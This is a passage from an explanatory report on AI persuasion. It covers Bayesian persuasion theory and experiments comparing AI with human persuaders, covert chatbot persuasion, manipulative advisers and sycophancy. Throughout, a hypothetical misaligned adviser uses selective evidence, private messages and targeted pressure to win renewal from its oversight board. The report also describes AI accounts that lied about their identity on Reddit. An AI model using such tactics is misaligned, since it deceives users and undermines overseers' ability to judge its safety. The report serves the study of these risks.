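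The prosecutor can't do any better, because if the test flagged more innocent people, fewer than half of those flagged would be guilty and the judge would acquit them all. The test doesn't make the judge's verdicts any more accurate. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), the same number as if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) reports a similar result for a misaligned AI. In the model, the AI knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions. A human tries to guess them, and the AI wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves her guessing no better than she would alone. She can gain when the answers are related, but the AI's reports remove at most half of the errors she would otherwise expect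 to make.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose instead that the grid board set the adviser's budget in proportion to the board's credence that the adviser was safe, and the adviser wanted to maximize its expected budget. No choice of tests would raise that expected budget, because any test that could raise the board's credence could also lower it, and the two effects must cancel on average.

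### How far a belief can move

In the example, the judge's credence ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3, her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the average posterior always equals the prior. If the judge expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. They also prove that correct updating puts no other restriction on how the posteriors are spread.

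The rule limits how likely the adviser is to persuade a rational listener. Let *p* be the listener's prior and *t* the credence the adviser wants to produce. A credence can't fall below 0, so if it reaches *t* with probability *q*, its average is at least *q* × *t*. The average must equal *p*, so *q* can be at most *p*/*t*. For the judge, this limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, which the prosecutor achieves.

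We can also work out the chance of convincing someone of a falsehood. A correct updater's beliefs are well calibrated, as Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, explains: of all the claims to which she gives a credence of 0.9, about 90% should be true. So when her credence reaches *t*, the claim is false at most a fraction 1 − *t* of the time. The cases in which it reaches *t* and the claim is true can't exceed *p*, so those in which it reaches *t* and the claim is false can't exceed *p*(1 − *t*)/*t*. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the probability that the claim is false, gives the chance of convincing her of a false claim:

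*p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*)

| Prior | Credence the adviser wants | Greatest chance of reaching it | Greatest chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 60% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 51% | 1% |
| 0.88 | 0.9 | 98% | 81% |

The top row is reassuring because an adviser has about one chance in a thousand of making a rational listener 90% sure of a false claim that she initially thought 1% likely. The bottom row describes the board member from the start of the report, who has a credence of 0.88 that the adviser is safe and votes to renew if it reaches 0.9. She has very little protection if the adviser is dangerous.

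An adviser who shows the listener every result can't escape the limit by testing until the results look good. Raising a credence from 0.01 to 0.9 takes evidence 891 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) describes a "universal bound": misleading evidence of strength *k* appears with probability at most 1/*k*, even if the investigator checks the data after every observation. For *k* = 891, that is again about 0.1%. *When several bayesians agree that there will be no reasoning* (1996) gives conditions under which no experiment can be certain to lower an investigator's credence in a hypothesis.

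But the limit applies to each claim separately. If an adviser has a thousand false claims in the top row, any one of which would serve its purpose, it might get a listener to believe roughly one of them.

### When the listener doesn't know how the adviser chose its evidence

All of this assumes that the listener knows the rule the adviser uses to produce and report evidence. A listener who doesn't know the rule may lose the protection.

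Suppose the adviser wants the board to believe that an upgrade would make the grid safer, and one board member has a credence of 0.3 that it would. The adviser shows her ten test results, all favourable. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds start at 3 to 7, or about 0.43. To update, she multiplies them by 1.5 for each result, which raises them to about 24.7, a credence of 0.96.

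That would be right if the adviser had run only ten tests. But suppose that each test has a 60% chance of a favourable result if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, and that the adviser ran 100 tests and showed her ten of the favourable ones. It could expect about 60 favourable results if the claim were true and about 40 if it were false, so it could almost certainly have shown her ten either way. A listener who knew this would learn almost nothing from them:

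| Tests the adviser ran | Credence of a listener who assumes there were only ten | Credence of a listener who knows the number and how the adviser selected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

The naive listener ends with a posterior of 0.96 whether or not the upgrade works, so her posterior no longer averages 0.3 and neither limit on belief applies to her. Yet every result she saw was genuine, and her arithmetic was correct. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the statistician Peter Armitage made a similar point about an investigator who deliberately stops collecting data once they have moved far enough from a hypothesis: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". The universal bound addresses his concern when the listener sees all the data, but not when the investigator hides some.

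*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a milder form of selection. The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each as strong as the test results above. Sometimes it shows her one at random, and sometimes it shows her whichever better supports her opinion. The researchers counted how often she became 99% sure of the false claim.

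A chatbot that could report only true facts still misled naive users more often than an impartial one, even when it flattered them in only one reply in ten. Users who were warned that the chatbot might be flattering them were misled much less often, but some still were. Selecting true facts misled these warned users more effectively than inventing false ones, probably because it left fewer signs for them to detect.

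This result is compatible with the limits on belief. If a listener starts at 0.5 and understands what the chatbot might be doing, her chance of becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the amounts of flattery she considers possible. With impartial evidence, she almost never becomes that sure of a falsehood within 100 rounds, so flattery can make this error more common without raising its chance above the limit.

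The chatbot's only goal in these simulations was to agree with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a related case, in which an AI generates examples that fit the user's own hypothesis and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. The user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

A listener might instead learn the adviser's rule from its record. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), the judge estimates how often the prosecutor misleads her from a limited number of past cases. Some uncertainty helps her, because the prosecutor gives her more information than he would if she knew his rule exactly. The grid board could learn the adviser's rule for forecasts this way, since it finds out the next day whether the power stayed on. It would learn much less about the rule for safety reports, because it may never find out which reports were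 misleading.

### Unsupported statements and checkable facts

The prosecutor gets his 60% only because he commits to a test and must report the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic in some settings, such as drug trials that researchers must register before they enrol anyone. In other settings an adviser can say whatever it likes without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. A prosecutor who could just declare each defendant guilty or innocent would always choose "guilty", so the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same case to illustrate how valuable commitment can be. Likewise, if a safe adviser and a dangerous one both wanted renewal, each would tell the board that it was safe, so the statement should not change the board's mind.

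Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that an expert whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will be deliberately vague, in effect reporting only the range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the listener can learn more the closer their interests are. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, the expert can reveal everything if their interests are identical, but talk achieves nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

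Even an expert who always wants the same outcome can sometimes be believed. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives an example in which a lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. She will pass a reform only if she is at least 75% confident that it is good. A think tank knows which reform is good, but whatever the truth, it values reform 2 at 2 points, reform 1 at 1 and doing nothing at 0. If she always followed its advice, it would always recommend reform 2.

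The think tank becomes credible by making its favourite recommendation less reliable. It recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. This recommendation raises the lawmaker's credence that reform 2 is good to exactly 0.75, where she is indifferent about passing it, and she passes it half the time. The think tank then expects 1 point from either recommendation, so it has no reason to deviate. If it could commit to the same pattern in advance, she could follow every recommendation and it would average 1.67 points. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser can never do better with any other form of communication than with full commitment.

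A more knowledgeable adviser can be better for the listener. Whitmeyer (2023) proves this in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* for advisers who always want the same outcome and whose motives are known, but notes that it does not hold for cheap talk in general.

Disclosure falls between committed tests and cheap talk. The adviser can withhold facts but can't lie about them, because the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats disclosure and cheap talk as two ends of a range, since in practice lying is often possible but has a downside for the liar. Under disclosure, the adviser can end up revealing everything. Suppose the grid adviser has a safety score that it can prove. An adviser with a perfect 100 would show it, so the listener would take silence to mean a score of at most 99. An adviser with 99 would then show its score too, so that the listener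 doesn't assume a lower one. The same reasoning continues down the scale, until only an adviser with the worst score has no reason to show it.

This works only if the board knows that the score exists and that the adviser has it. If the adviser has found a weakness that nobody else has thought of, the board can't infer anything from its silence. An adviser can also do harm by leaving beliefs as they are. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a decision-maker who doesn't know whether an AI shares her aims. In that model, a hostile AI can report that useful data are uninformative, so that she never acts on them.

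### Persuading a board of five

When several people decide together, an adviser can sometimes exceed the limit that applies to each of them alone. Suppose each of the five board members has a credence of 0.3 that the upgrade is worth buying, and will vote for it if that credence reaches 0.5. The adviser needs three votes and wants the upgrade bought whether or not it is worth buying. If all five members see the same evidence, the board is in the same position as the judge, and the upgrade passes at most 60% of the time.

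Private messages can raise the upgrade's chance of passing to 80%. When the upgrade is good, the adviser encourages all five members. When it is bad, the adviser encourages three members chosen at random and discourages the other two with probability 5/7, and discourages everyone with probability 2/7. Each member is therefore encouraged 3/7 of the time when the upgrade is bad, the same rate at which the prosecutor's test flags the innocent. An encouraged member then has a credence of 0.5 that the upgrade is good and votes yes. The upgrade passes in the 30% of cases where it is good and in five sevenths of the 70% where it is bad, for a total of 80%.

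No member has believed more than the evidence warranted. But the scheme fails if they compare messages before the vote, because the adviser discourages members only when the upgrade is bad, so a single discouraging message would give it away. It also fails if a member realises that her vote makes a difference only when the others are split, which happens only when the upgrade is bad. If the board required a unanimous vote, the adviser would be back to 60%.

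Yachbes and Tardos cite research by Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu, who found that the best single message to a group can be hard even to approximate, while private messages are often easier to work out. Greater intelligence might therefore help an adviser get closer to the limit when it must address everyone at once.

### How real listeners update

People don't update their beliefs like the judge does. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and report their belief after each of its messages. In an analysis of 84 conversations, people fell into two groups of similar size. One group ended only 0.04 closer to the AI's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The other moved by 0.44 on average, with a large early shift and then a partial drift back.

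A rational listener's credence should not drift predictably. If she could tell it would later fall, she should not have raised it so far. The pattern therefore suggests that many people overreact to the first good arguments they hear, although some of the drift could be random variation in how they report their beliefs.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener that treats each argument as evidence about a small network of related beliefs and weights it by its relevance and rhetorical style. A language model scored the simulated listener's behaviour 81 out of 100 for how humanlike it was, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for an ordinary chatbot playing the listener. Like the naive board member with her ten test results, the simulated listener doesn't correct for the persuader having chosen which arguments to make. Real people may not either, which would fit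 the finding that chatbots persuade better when they pack their answers with facts. But a high score from a language model is weak evidence of how people reason.

### What greater intelligence would change

If a listener updates correctly and knows how an adviser selects its evidence, her average posterior will equal her prior, even if the adviser is superintelligent. The adviser will also almost never convince such a listener of a false claim that she initially considers very unlikely. By her own estimate, she can't end up worse off on average than if she had ignored the adviser, because she can always ignore it.

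But a superintelligence could make it much harder for a listener to meet these conditions. It could run or search through far more tests than anyone could track, and find patterns of selection that nobody would think to look for. It could also choose which questions the board considers, and focus on those where members are already close to the threshold.

In a forum question titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the economists' model could help people learn safely from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the model assumes the evidence is truthful, when getting an AI to tell the truth is the bigger challenge. The model also assumes that the judge updates correctly, and Charlie Steiner thought a real AI might get the judge to do something else.

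A board member who suspects she can't work out how the adviser selects its evidence can still ignore its report and keep her prior. She has that option however intelligent the adviser is, but she loses more by using it as the adviser becomes more useful. If nine in ten of its reports contain warnings the grid needs, ignoring every report to protect herself from the rest would mean missing those warnings.

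## How far AI has moved beliefs in experiments and in everyday use

The economists' limits on persuasion protect a listener who updates correctly and knows how her adviser chose its evidence. Few people do both, so we need experiments to learn how far an AI can move their beliefs. In most of these experiments, people agree to a conversation and the AI argues openly. More recently, researchers have hidden the persuasion inside a chatbot that people were using for other purposes. In an experiment that tried both methods, open argument changed opinions about ten times as much as hidden persuasion.

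### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled humans. They first posted it in June 2026 and have since retitled it and added a follow-up. Its four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three that measured political opinions, participants exchanged typed messages about one of ten British policy proposals without being told whether their partner was human. The researchers told the AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade by giving information.

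The researchers gave the humans a good chance of winning. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against the AI. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who voted on which issues everyone would argue and did about eight hours of paid research. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performer in each group won £1,000.

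| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments beat the AI by more than chance would explain. The AI also led on all ten issues. Among people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the groups of humans.

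For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with software built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

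The contest took place in writing and between strangers, which favored the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans they tested. They also had to block pasting so that nobody could use an AI's words, but this prevented the humans from using prepared answers.

### Why the AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds and keep its messages to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

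The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Similarly, in an earlier British study, which AISI says tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues, LSE reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

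These results don't prove that more claims make a message more persuasive. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and their restriction also changed the length and speed of the messages. Even if the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

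With the same time and the same number of words, the AI was about as persuasive as well-prepared champions. Its advantage came from writing more than five times as much, and there was no sign in the experiments that it had found arguments beyond human ability.

### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. People gave 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser than after a neutral chat, and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI. A larger share of people gave after talking with the AI than with a canvasser, and the average gift was also higher.

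The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but very little money was at stake. The pound was a bonus from the researchers, and nobody had to commit to regular payments, which charities often ask for. The result shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, but not that it could persuade someone to give up money they would miss.

In experiments, AI has also persuaded people to sign petitions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent an average of seven minutes trying to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed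 to receive emails. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes the larger increase as a rise from about 21% to about 40%.

AISI included the petition result in a December 2026 review of two years of its own research, which involved more than 80,000 participants. AISI concluded that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations. The review is a useful summary, but it does not independently confirm the results, because AISI researchers helped run both the expert contests and the petition experiments.

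The petition experiments complicate the explanation that AI persuades through the claims it makes. Telling the AI to inform people about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The versions of the AI and its instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

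Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different processes. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. This is plausible, but one experiment compared only 15 versions and the other only eight, too few to rule out a moderate link between opinions and actions. The eight strategies also increased signing by similar amounts, which makes a link harder to detect.

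If they are right, an AI could affect a vote without changing anyone's mind. A member of the grid board who already leaned towards renewal but meant to ask for a delay might need only a push to vote that day. A survey of the board's opinions before and after the push would not detect its effect.

### How much remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to answer the questions again, and 2,782 from the opinion experiments did so, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

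About four and a half months after the first donation test, the researchers gave people another £1 bonus and ran a second. Neither those who had talked with the AI nor those who had talked with a canvasser donated detectably more than the control group.

The small effect on opinions that remained after ten months is evidence that some people had changed their minds. Participants who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer that much later. The follow-up was also longer than in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, where an effect lasted two months. But most of the change had disappeared, so a single conversation seems a poor way to produce a lasting shift in public opinion.

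Fading gives less protection when someone makes a decision soon after the conversation. If the grid adviser speaks to the board in the morning and the board votes that afternoon, what the members believe ten months later doesn't affect the result. The adviser could also talk to them again before the next vote. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

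### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested repeated influence in a setting closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join a paid study. The 4,423 who enrolled spent four weeks getting used to the service through tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

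For the next eight weeks, the chatbot was instructed to argue against the views of 1,422 people on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. Everyone else used the same chatbot without this instruction. The final survey offered 632 of them a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view of UBI, and about four in five took part.

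The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated answers to one survey question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as votes. Covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

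One reason for the difference is that UBI rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject partly because it was easy to connect to everyday questions about work and money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic questions to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study.

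Lack of exposure accounts for only about a factor of two in the tenfold difference. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If only these additional people changed their beliefs, dividing the group's average shift of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives their average shift, roughly 0.07. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, and this remaining factor of five comes from the weakness of what people heard.

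The weak effect of the covert conversations is unsurprising, since the sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Several brief mentions did not make up for this. People in the third of the covert group whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for raising UBI heard more than twice as many arguments as those in the bottom third, but their views shifted no more.

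The effect may also have faded between mentions. It was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among everyone who had one in the previous week. But people chose when to have these conversations, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The same service produced a larger effect when the subject was certain to come up. Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It secretly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

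This is closer to the grid adviser's position than the UBI experiment is. The board asks about the adviser's safety every year, so the adviser doesn't have to wait for a chance to discuss it.

### Whether people noticed

On a five-point scale, the covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages, so their suspicions had no visible effect on how they used it during the study.

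The open conversation made people more suspicious that the AI was trying to persuade them. Their suspicion rose by 1.55 standard deviations, about twelve times as much as it did with the covert argument. The open conversation was also about ten times as persuasive, so secrecy seems to have reduced persuasion nearly as much as it reduced suspicion.

These are averages, so we can't tell whether a few people were sure or many were slightly uneasy. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which users of an ordinary chatbot would not expect. In the experiment with professional analysts, by contrast, nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned a view. The analysts had asked it for help with the decisions it was trying to influence, so its opinions may have seemed less out of place.

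### The Reddit experiment

The Zurich researchers who secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView in 2025 went further than Velez and colleagues, because their accounts lied about who they were. Besides the invented rape victim, Linch mentions one account that posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people who replied had not agreed to take part in research, and some may have shared painful experiences with a machine because they believed its story. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

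Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI trying to gain power would not follow ethical guidelines either. That is a fair point about the setting, but the design makes the result hard to interpret. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users, which doesn't measure how often they succeeded. If most users rarely change anyone's mind, an account could outrank nearly all of them and still usually fail.

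The comparison was also uneven because ordinary users reply when they feel like it, and most have no reason to try as hard as a debater competing for £1,000. The accounts used both arguments and invented life stories, so we can't tell how much of their success came from each. The experiment shows that AI accounts could change minds on a public forum while lying about their identity, but it is far weaker evidence about how much they would outperform a skilled human equally willing to lie.

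### How often people discuss politics with an AI

Only 1.7% of voters replied to the texting campaign in the midterms. 虎嗅网, a Chinese site summarising a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 out of 8,000 people, or about 0.9%, were willing to talk about politics with an AI. If an AI moved each of those 73 people by 13 points, average opinion among the 8,000 would move by about 0.12 points. If the effect then faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 0.02 points would remain after ten months.

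People sometimes raise political subjects with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote, and 5.75% touched more broadly on politics, public policy or social issues. For a service with many millions of users, that last share is a large number of conversations.

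Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably unusually politically engaged, and that such people tend to be the hardest to persuade. A company that wanted to influence an election through its chatbot could therefore wait for users to raise politics, and reach mostly people with firm views, or raise it itself and risk being noticed.

### The results side by side

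The studies used different scales, so the sizes of their effects are not all directly comparable:

| Experiment | Setting and duration | Effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: opinions | One open conversation, median 14 minutes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues: donations | One open conversation, median 10 minutes | 21 pence more from a £1 bonus | Nothing detectable after about 4.5 months |
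| Hackenburg and colleagues: petitions | One open conversation, average 7 minutes | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed | Signing is a single act |
| Velez and colleagues: open argument about UBI | One conversation | 0.36 SD, or 21 points in a mock ballot | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues: covert argument about UBI | Eight weeks of ordinary use | 0.034 SD, or 1 point in a mock ballot | Not measured |
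| Velez and colleagues: covert argument about social media | Paid discussions over nine days | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD after three weeks, 0.03 after nine |
| Zurich researchers: Reddit | Replies on a public forum | 98th percentile of users | Unknown |

Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the UBI experiment ended, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how long the effect of the open conversation lasted.

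### What the results imply for a superintelligence

Tadepalli cites a 2025 analysis that pooled seven earlier studies and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. A year later, AI was beating champions, but the experiments had changed along with the models. Tadepalli notes that the earlier results depended heavily on the topic, the model, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from testing AI under conditions that suit it better, so the trend may be a poor guide to how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

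Current models' persuasive advantage over humans can't grow much further, at least in a short conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation. At an ordinary 240 words a minute, those take about 8 minutes to read, more than half of a typical 14-minute conversation. Going from 12 claims to 37 made the AI about 4 points more persuasive. If each tripling of claims adds a similar amount, as the data suggest, another 4 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual length of about 50 words per claim, that would be nearly 6,000 words and 25 minutes of reading.

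To persuade people far better than today's models, a superintelligence would therefore need some other advantage, such as better arguments, a deeper understanding of each listener or better timing. The experiments don't rule out such an advantage, but they contain little evidence for it. The AI tied with the debaters when speed and length were equal, which suggests that today's models don't yet have one.

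The covert experiment is just as hard to extrapolate from, for different reasons. Velez and colleagues tested their two models before the launch, and one conversation about UBI with either model moved opinions by more than half a standard deviation. But in the experiment they gave the chatbot a deliberately cautious instruction, and it mentioned UBI in only 11% of the conversations that a classifier judged to contain an opening for it. A more capable system might use many more of those openings without seeming forced, although the people who heard more arguments in this experiment were no more persuaded.

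The chatbot also had to argue with everyone in its group about the same subject, whether or not they were close to changing their minds. A strategic adviser could concentrate on the one board member whose vote was in doubt. It could also choose its subject. In American experiments that Scientific American describes, opinions changed most among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, more than in contests between candidates. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. The grid board likewise has no long-held views about the adviser's safety tests.

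The chatbot also did not control what else people read or heard about UBI. Its users could see the news, talk to their families and ask another chatbot, and the experiment added only a few sentences to all of that. By contrast, the board has few sources of information about the grid adviser that the adviser has not helped to produce. None of these experiments tested influence through reports, summaries or the choice of which tests to run, which is how the adviser would have most of its influence.

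There is also a gap in the evidence on long relationships with AI. Trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot rose only slightly during the four weeks before the covert argument began, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The covert argument had a larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot more, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes AISI research on AI companions in which people sought more of the AI's company over time while enjoying it less. That research measured attachment, not changes in belief, but it suggests that an AI could keep someone's attention for much longer than a 14-minute conversation.

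## Detecting influence by measuring people and messages

Asking the board members whether the grid adviser had shaped their beliefs would be easy but unreliable, because people often don't realise that an AI has changed their views. Researchers therefore compare the beliefs of people who used different AI systems or none, or look for signs of influence in the AI's messages.

### Why asking people fails

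*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in which most people called harmful advisers helpful. Its 233 participants faced ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Participants rated all four, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and then rated them again. Some had a neutral adviser, and others had one with a hidden aim. The adviser with the hidden aim was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the good one. The rest had an adviser with the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

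In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases after talking with either manipulative adviser, compared with 13% for the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rates were about 60% and 28%, though the preprint's abstract gives 36% for the neutral adviser. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the version published in *PNAS* in September 2026, the manipulative advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times.

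The helpfulness ratings below come from the published version, and the figures on suspicion from the preprint:

| Adviser | Called it helpful: financial | Called it helpful: emotional | Mentioned a possible hidden motive: financial | Mentioned a possible hidden motive: emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

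A company would probably be pleased if its product scored 86.8% for helpfulness. That score looks worrying only when compared with the neutral adviser's 97.5%. In the emotional scenarios, even that comparison shows almost no difference between the neutral adviser and the one with only a hidden aim.

Nobody asked the participants about ulterior motives. A direct question might have uncovered more suspicion, but it might also have made users of the neutral adviser suspicious. The list of tactics did not reliably make the adviser more persuasive, yet in the financial scenarios about twice as many people mentioned a hidden motive when the adviser had the list. With only about 39 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, an adviser with a hidden aim would do better to avoid those tactics.

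User approval can also be misleading, since people tend to like an assistant that flatters them. Cheng (2026) reports that AI models affirm the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than humans do. *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the model distorted what users believed, valued or did. Users approved of most of the conversations where this happened.

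Telling people about the influence doesn't necessarily help them correct for it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty using software whose suggestions favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side without their noticing, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for flattering chatbots. A board member who knows that the adviser's reports are too reassuring may still not know how much of her confidence comes from them.

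### Comparing people who used different AI systems

A randomised trial can detect influence even if nobody notices it. Herdağdelen and colleagues used one to measure how far analysts followed an agent's lean, but because a coin flip set the lean, the trial could not show which way an ordinary agent leans. To find that out, researchers could randomly assign people to have the AI or not, or to have one of two AI systems, and then compare their beliefs.

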